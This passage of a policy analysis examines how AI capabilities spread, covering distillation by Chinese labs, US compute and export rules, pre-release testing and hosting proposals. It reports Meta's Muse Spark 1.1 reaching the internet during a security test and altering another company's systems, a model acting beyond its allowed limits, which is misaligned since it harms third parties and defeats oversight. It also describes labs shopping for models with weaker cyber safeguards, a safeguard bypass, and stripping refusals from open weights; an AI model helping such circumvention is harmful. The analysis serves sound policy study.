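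A rough calculation indicates what a company could do just below the threshold. If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and training achieves 40 percent of that, 750 chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per weight per token. The first row below applies this to the high estimate of Moonshot's Claude data and a model that uses 30 billion of its weights for each token.

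| Task | Training compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 230 billion tokens | 4 × 10²² FLOP | Under 2 days |
| Repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, by Epoch's estimate | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 7 months |
| Reach the American states' threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10 years |

The rule could thus seriously hinder the training of a new flagship model but would barely affect a company fine-tuning an existing model on answers it had already collected. This counts against Anthropic's argument that limits on chips also limit distillation, at least for simple fine-tuning. The argument is stronger for large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to generate and test huge numbers of its own attempts.

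Tighter defences against distillation and the computing rule complement each other because they affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would sooner affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

### Early reports of delays

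Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by November 26, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Business Times. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another unnamed source said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more only if it lost all its overseas computing. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

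This resembles a natural experiment, which compares outcomes before and after a policy change, but the comparison is very weak. The sources are anonymous, and people inside a company may prefer to blame American restrictions for a delay that has other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's existing model, so it could have run late for ordinary technical reasons. That same week, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claimed that it matched models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

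The computing rule is unlikely to have caused the delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, and existing operators still had months to get licences. The tighter defences are a more plausible cause because they began earlier. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast for a complete loss of overseas computing, which may never happen if officials grant some of the licences.

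Both companies are also looking for substitutes. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's become harder to copy, according to one of Reuters' sources. It is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen at first, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

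Differences between the companies may eventually help separate the two causes. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. If the computing rule matters more, those two should fall behind Z.ai and DeepSeek during 2027. If the defences matter more, companies that relied heavily on American models should slow down wherever their chips are, while ByteDance, which says it avoids distillation, should be less affected. The first reported delay was at Z.ai, which was already working with Huawei. That fits the second explanation better, but one late model is not enough to establish a pattern.

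Even a real delay would have a limited effect on how soon dangerous capabilities spread. Suppose each new flagship is three months behind the closed frontier at release. The lag grows until the next release, so it averages three months plus half the interval between releases. Doubling that interval from six months to 12 would raise the average lag from six months to nine. The extra three months would be valuable to defenders, but only if no other company released an equally capable open model in the meantime.

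### What the developers' conduct changed

Z.ai's preparations for GLM-5.3 provide the clearest evidence that a leading developer's conduct can affect diffusion. According to Anthropic, Z.ai researchers built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and tried to have Fable solve them. Fable's cyber safeguards made its answers much less useful, and the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

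Anthropic is describing the success of its own product here, but it also reports that Z.ai found an older Anthropic model easier to use. This suggests that a requirement covering only one company, or only each company's newest model, would mostly send distillers to other models. A rule that set a minimum standard for every capable model offered by the leading developers would leave them fewer alternatives. The American state laws contain no such requirement. The developers tightened their defences largely because distillation threatened their business, and a company less worried about being copied would have had less reason to do so.

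The laws that covered Anthropic and OpenAI also did nothing to stop the companies that trained the student models. Even if a company as large as Alibaba met California's thresholds, the law would not forbid it to train on answers from a competitor's model, and California would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer in China. Because entity-level rules on American developers could not reach the companies training the student models, the federal government instead regulated the data centres and chip sellers that Chinese developers rely on. This was in effect a capability-level rule, since it controlled how capabilities spread.

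That control came too late to affect GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public. It is unknown how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from the models Z.ai used after it gave up on Fable.

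## Proposals that attach duties to the capability itself

The Commerce Department's rule on overseas computing power applies before anyone has trained a model. Other capability-level proposals would apply later, for example when a developer is ready to release a model, when a website offers the model's weights for download, or when a customer asks to use the model.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must act | What it could reach that a rule on large developers misses |
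|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | The model is capable enough to need them | The developer and the tester | A small or foreign company's open model |
| Federal review before release | The model passes a classified threshold for hacking ability | Developers who volunteer | A small company's closed model |
| Hosting and cloud duties | A model has failed a test | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Copies that strangers have altered |
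| Export controls on weights | Someone sends powerful weights abroad | Whoever sends them | Weights held by a customer or cloud company |
| Penalties for distillation | A company obtains a model's outputs by fraud | The company that distils | The student model's developer |
| Tiered access | A user asks for a capable model | Providers, under a regulator | The user |

### Compulsory tests before release

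In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory safety tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Before release, developers would have to test for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risks, which arise when a model acts against its developer's intentions. He opposes a blanket ban on open weights and thinks tests should determine whether a particular open model is too dangerous.

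Because this rule would apply regardless of training compute or developer revenue, it could cover the distilled student model in the earlier example, which none of the three state laws covered. But Amodei did not specify who would run the tests, what the threshold would be or what would happen if a model failed, and the proposal's effect depends on all three.

OpenAI would give the testing to CAISI, the federal centre that has already assessed several Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners conduct all the examinations at first. Accredited private firms could join once there were enough of them, but the government would still conduct some examinations in every field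 of risk to check the firms' results.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes setting the threshold with a hazard scale like those American agencies use for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal scientific, security and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. Unlike the EU's moving standard, a fixed scale would keep a dangerous model at the same hazard level after better models appeared.

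Regulators would still need a way to decide which models to test. ARI's blueprint would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Based on Epoch's compute estimate, DeepSeek V4-Pro would not be covered, and it isn't covered by the state laws either. ARI expects compute to become a worse guide to capability and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

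Alternatively, every general-purpose model could take a short screening test, with full tests only for those that score highly. For example, five attempts at each of AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks would cost about $2,100, at the $6.12 per task that AISI reported for GLM-5.2. Harder tasks and staff time would add to this, but any company that can train a capable model could afford it. An outside laboratory would have to run the screen, because a developer would have a reason not to test its own model thoroughly.

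Some proposals also cover what should happen after a failure. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. ARI would let senior officials halt a model's development or use in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This works for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off. Once open weights have been released, an emergency order comes too late, so the government has to decide before release.

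A closed model that failed a test could often pass later if its developer added better filters and monitoring. Downloaded weights don't include those safeguards, so a sensible test of an open model would measure what it can do after someone has removed its refusals. The same model might pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. A rule with the same wording for open and closed models would block open ones more often.

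This would help Anthropic, which sells only closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Their suspicion is understandable, but it doesn't show that the tests would be unfair. In experiments, people removed a model's refusals within minutes, which suggests that open and closed versions of the same model differ in how dangerous they are.

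The harder objection is that a foreign developer could skip the test and publish its model's weights anyway. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from them. That is plausible for pandemics, which cross borders, but less so for hacking tools, which a government may want for itself.

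### Federal review before release

The United States already reviews some models before release, although participation is officially voluntary. President Trump set up the scheme on June 2, 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together.

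The trigger is a capability, so a small company's model could qualify. But the test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model has crossed it. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

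#### Legal basis

The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and the law. Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement lawfully, either an existing one, which he did not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

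The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch in July.

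The order against Anthropic came three days after Fable 5's launch. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order cited a disputed way of bypassing the model's safeguards and "emerging and foundational technologies", a term from a 2018 export-control law. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic could not easily have checked every customer's nationality, which may explain how an export-control power stopped a domestic launch.

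The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to write the rules for such decisions, including mandatory disclosure and court review, because a president could otherwise favour one company or political party in secret. The centre is a long-standing critic of the administration, but its concern would apply to any president with the same powers.

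#### Open models

The scheme does not cover open models. Developers can submit closed models, but the framework that officials finished in August explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. Outsiders cannot check the wording. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and remained so in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know.

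MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that exempting open-weight models from federal review makes no sense. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a security test because of a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, this could allow Meta to avoid federal review of version 1.2, even though nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

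Critics object that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. But a reviewer can test the model with its safeguards removed, much as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because a company that hosts a model can close the account of someone who tries.

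Congress could make the review compulsory and include open models, but it may not have the votes. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures such as compulsory incident reports.

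### Model-hosting sites and cloud providers

MacCarthy would ban models that fail their assessment and enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The duty would fall on a few companies subject to American law, wherever the model came from. It could also cover the thousands of models that people have stripped of their refusals, which no rule on the original developer can remove.

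The Trump administration considered a different hosting rule in 2025. Axios reports that a draft order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The rule would have depended on a model's nationality, so it would not have covered an equally dangerous American model. It would also have encouraged hosts to drop harmless Chinese models, because few companies would guarantee software they didn't write.

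A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the code, and people routinely fine-tune, merge and compress models. The site would have to compare weights or behaviour to catch altered copies, which is slower and less certain.

Cloud companies face a different problem, because dangerous use can take little computing power. An open model with 750 billion parameters, about the size of Z.ai's flagships in 2026, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That fits on ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each and together would rent for $20 an hour at $2 per chip. The November rule on overseas computing applies at roughly 750 chips, so a similar threshold for cloud companies would miss these customers. The companies would have to check identities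 for much smaller rentals or look at what their customers run, which many businesses would resist.

Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals still get them. He says people seeking a banned model would need a hosting site or a cloud server that an American ban can reach.

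MacCarthy overstates how much attackers need these services. Attackers can share a model's files directly, download them from a site in another country, or run the model on their own chips. A ban would still deter people who lack the patience or skill to do this. It would therefore do more against common cybercrime, where each deterred criminal means fewer victims, than against a biological attack, where one determined group might be enough.

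A ban would also apply to defenders. If GLM-5.2 had been a banned model, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used it to investigate the July attack unless the ban exempted security work.

### Export controls on weights

The United States briefly had a rule that treated model weights as a controlled export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applied to anyone who sent the weights abroad, which could have included a cloud company or customer as well as the developer.

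The rule exempted published weights. A company needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to one customer in a restricted country, but it could publish the same weights for everyone, including that customer, without one.

The exemption also grew as open models improved. The bureau excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would divert weights worse than those they could download for free. A single open release could therefore lift the controls on every weaker closed model. Many models fine-tuned from open weights were also exempt, provided the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher.

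The bureau defended the exemption on the grounds that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time. No prominent open model was then close to the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The rule did not restrict developers that wanted to publish their models, but it could still have discouraged private transfers to foreign governments, because few companies would have given away a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence.

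The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The action against Fable a year later had a similar gap. It removed a closed model that had filters and monitoring, and five weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose weights no American order could withdraw. Extending export controls to published weights would close the gap for American developers, but it would lead to a court fight over free speech and still leave Moonshot free to publish.

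### Penalties for distillation

Legislators have also proposed bills against distillation, including the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 unless it becomes law first. The government may not need a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories in July 2026, and Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that existing law is sufficient.

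Fedasiuk would punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He considers a ban on distillation unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Even if a ban worked, it would protect two or three leading companies and harm everyone else who builds on their models. His approach would cover the company that trains the student model, which the state laws do not.

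One possible penalty is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that American firms often need a licence to supply. Listing would threaten Alibaba, which does business in many countries, more than a small laboratory that gives its models away. Neither sanctions nor the list would withdraw weights that a company has already published, so they would work mainly by discouraging the next campaign.

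Fedasiuk's test is also easier to apply to some cases than others. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is plainly fraud, but buying transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, is less clear. A company could also distil a dangerous skill from an open model honestly and without breaking any rule. Fedasiuk expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese developers but not halt them, because they also do serious research of their own. An anti-distillation law would therefore protect American companies' investments better than it would control a capability, though even a modest delay could help defenders.

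### Access that depends on the user

A government could decide who may use a model, rather than whether its developer may release it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers, which national AI safety institutes or a similar body would administer.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
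| Exploration | Research and development | Users who register, with stricter checks for more capable models | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | The most capable systems | Vetted organisations, with records of their use | Not available for download |

A regulator would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. For example, a moderately capable agent that can act for long periods without supervision could belong in the frontier tier because of its autonomy alone, even if its developer sold it as a teaching aid.

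Such a system could catch a dangerous customer of a well-behaved developer. It would also give defenders a lawful way to use capable models without the ordinary filters. *Beyond the Binary* proposes something closer to a rule on developers, in which the openness of a release would depend on how well the developer has shown it to be safe. Toh and Jain focus on who may obtain the capability after release.

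The top tier can work only while no equally capable model is free to download. Toh and Jain reply that the tiers preserve a developer's ability to monitor users and revoke access, even though they do not eliminate misuse. That is true of the models inside the system, but monitoring and revocation do little about a person who fails the identity check and downloads a Chinese model instead.

Toh and Jain's proposal also mixes the two meanings of "frontier". The top tier is for systems at or near the frontier, but they want tests of dangerous capabilities to set the tier's lower boundary. These criteria will conflict once a dangerous model has fallen well behind the best ones.

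Whoever controls the list of approved users would also have considerable power. The federal review already includes a form of tiered access through its trusted partners, and Just Security notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. A company left off the list might never learn why. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem without making the vetting useless.

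### The case for leaving open models alone

On July 24, 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon published a letter defending open weights. It had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argued that outsiders may be unable to see when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They said open models let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

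Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power. But Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, also signed after first abstaining. The July attack on Hugging Face supports part of the letter, since closed models did the damage and an open one helped with the investigation.

Amodei agrees that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He disputes the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He would use tests to answer both questions. Tests can measure what a model helps an attacker do, but they are less suited to predicting how many defenders will use it or how well they will use it, so they would settle only part of the dispute.

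The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and closed models and abandon export controls that fail. It also argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to stop abuse. Anthropic's bans on suspicious accounts support this. But someone who runs an open model at home has no access provider, so enforcement by providers is weakest for the open models the center wants to preserve.

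The same article criticises Dean Ball, who co-wrote the main proposal for entity-level rules and now works at OpenAI. Ball argues that open models discourage investment at the frontier and would eventually leave the state to provide AI as public infrastructure. The centre replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. This dispute is about who will pay for new models, and a government could agree with either side and still want to test whether those models help with weapons.

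#### Competition and speech

Small companies may struggle with any approval system. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had seen the White House framework while open-source developers were largely left out. Just Security adds that leading firms may welcome a partnership with the government that protects their position. Compulsory tests with published rules would avoid the secrecy. A cheap screening test would limit costs for small developers, but full tests and the wait for results would still burden a start-up more than Google.

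The James Madison Institute fears that a government able to delay a release could demand changes to a model's answers about politics. A company losing revenue each day of the delay would find it hard to refuse. The danger is greatest when officials decide in private, using criteria they can change. A published test of whether a model can help with weapons, with a right to appeal to a court, would leave less room for such demands. It would not settle whether the Constitution lets the government stop someone from publishing model weights at all.

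#### Rivals abroad

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. An American test that Chinese developers could ignore would therefore mainly burden the American companies trying to compete with them. An essay in Just Security criticizes a proposal to restrict American open releases on related grounds, arguing that export controls delay competitors but produce no scientific breakthroughs at home.

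MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling any model, foreign or domestic, in the United States. This would give Chinese companies a reason to submit their models and give the U.S. government something to bargain with in talks with China. It would work best on companies that want American customers. A developer that cares more about influence or prestige could forgo the market and publish its model anyway.

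### Accepting diffusion and investing in defence

Toner, Bernardi and colleagues, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor all put more weight on preparing for capabilities to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to confine AI to a few trusted developers makes society fragile, because safety then depends on the confinement holding. They would put defences closer to where harm occurs. For example, a request for an email often doesn't reveal whether the email will be used for fraud, but the recipient's mail filter can check the sender and the links, no matter which model wrote the message.

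Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For a power grid, avoiding an attack might mean prosecuting people who prepare one, defending against it might mean separating the control systems from the internet, and remedying the damage might mean keeping spare transformers and rehearsing a restart. These measures could complement every proposal above, but their success depends on having enough time to act, and cyberattacks and biological attacks differ greatly in how much time they allow.

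#### Cyberattacks

Trump's June order includes a plan for cyber defence as well as the release review. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, which would search for software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. Another agency was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The plan uses closed models' lead over open ones to protect organisations that could not do the work themselves.

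Suppose a leading model finds a serious flaw in software used by 10,000 hospitals, and open models can find it five months later. The software's maker issues a fix after one month. If half of the remaining hospitals install it each month, 625 are still exposed when open models catch up. If old equipment slows installation so that it takes four months for half of them to install it, 5,000 are exposed. Releasing the open model four months later would reduce that to 2,500, still four times as many as with faster updates. Helping hospitals update faster may therefore protect more of them than delaying the open model.

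The hospitals may have less time than this because a published fix reveals the flaw, as Epoch's test with Firefox fixes showed. Funding is also limited. The order told the federal budget office to look for funds in existing grant programmes, far short of the massive investment Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended.

#### Biology

Amodei's main argument against relying on resilience is about biology. He worries that capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American covid-19 vaccine programme, as a comparison. The United States authorised the first vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and making and distributing enough doses took much longer.

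A gap of a few months between closed and open models would be too short for that kind of response. Warning can still help if governments use it to prepare defences that work against many pathogens, such as stockpiles of masks, better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks. Suppliers can also screen orders for synthetic DNA before filling them. Zvi noted in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy on such screening by late November 2026. Screening is a capability-level control on a physical bottleneck, and it applies whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none. It would help less if attackers could make what they need from unscreened materials, a possibility that worries Amodei.

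The case for compulsory tests is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, but the evidence of present danger is weaker. The small 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices on the central tasks. A test that measured only how well models answer biology questions might block useful models and fail to identify the ones that help people do the physical work. Repeating the trial with newer models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, would give regulators a better basis for setting the threshold.
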